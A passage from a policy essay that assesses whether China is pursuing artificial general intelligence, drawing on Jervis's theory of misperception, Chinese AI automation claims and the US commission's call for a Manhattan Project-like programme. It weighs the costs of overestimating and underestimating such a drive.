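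Jervis also warned that an index loses its value when the sender knows others are watching it. If Chinese officials learn that American analysts look for giant clusters, they have a reason to hide one or to spread the work over several sites. Chan argues that if there were a hidden project, the government would have stopped company founders from talking about AGI. This is only weak evidence against one, since a state can run a secret project while the public discusses the subject freely. Silence might even reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

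Qian shows that actions can mislead too. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of AI agents' work back into model training. The institute claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would recognise these as early steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. An analyst who searches only for that term will miss such work. However, the work is weak evidence of a national AGI drive, because any software company would like to automate its programming.

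Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see other states' behaviour as more centralised and better coordinated than it is. City policies, ministry calls, army essays and founders' speeches look like parts of one plan when a foreign reader attributes them all to "China". ChinaTalk makes the same point when it criticises its own question for assuming "a monolith where none exists".

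### The costs of being wrong

American policy already depends on these judgements. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It also recommended giving AI suppliers the highest priority rating in defence contracting. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. American leaders pursued it partly because they feared that Germany would build them first, but Germany turned out to have no comparable programme.

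If China has no AGI drive, an American crash programme could create one. Chinese leaders would find a vast public project with the declared aim of beating their country much harder to dismiss than a speech. Jervis called this a spiral, in which each side takes the other's precautions as proof of hostile plans. Both governments would then have less time to make their systems safe. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears that if China decides late to pursue AGI, it might make greater sacrifices to catch up, with dangerous results.

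Underestimating China's pursuit of AGI could be as serious a mistake as overestimating it. If the leadership does have a drive for AGI, or starts one after an American breakthrough, a complacent United States might relax its export controls or neglect the security of its laboratories. It might also look only for giant clusters of chips and overlook progress in robots that learn in the physical world, which many of the scientists Qian describes expect to lead to AGI. Chan describes a country that waits and then copies, so even a correct judgement about Chinese intentions today might be out of date within a year.

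The error in counting provinces could change policy. If a government thinks there is a 24% chance that China has an AGI drive, a policy that is right only if the drive exists makes sense if missing a drive would do more than about three times as much harm as wrongly assuming one. At 76%, the same policy makes sense even if missing a drive would do only a third as much harm. A government that counted ten copied documents as separate evidence could therefore start a race that one document would not have justified.

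A Manhattan Project for AGI has to meet this test because it is expensive and hard to reverse. Better tracking of large Chinese computing sites, stronger protection of American models against theft, and agreed limits on military AI all cost far less. They could be worthwhile even if the chance of a Chinese AGI drive is 12%.
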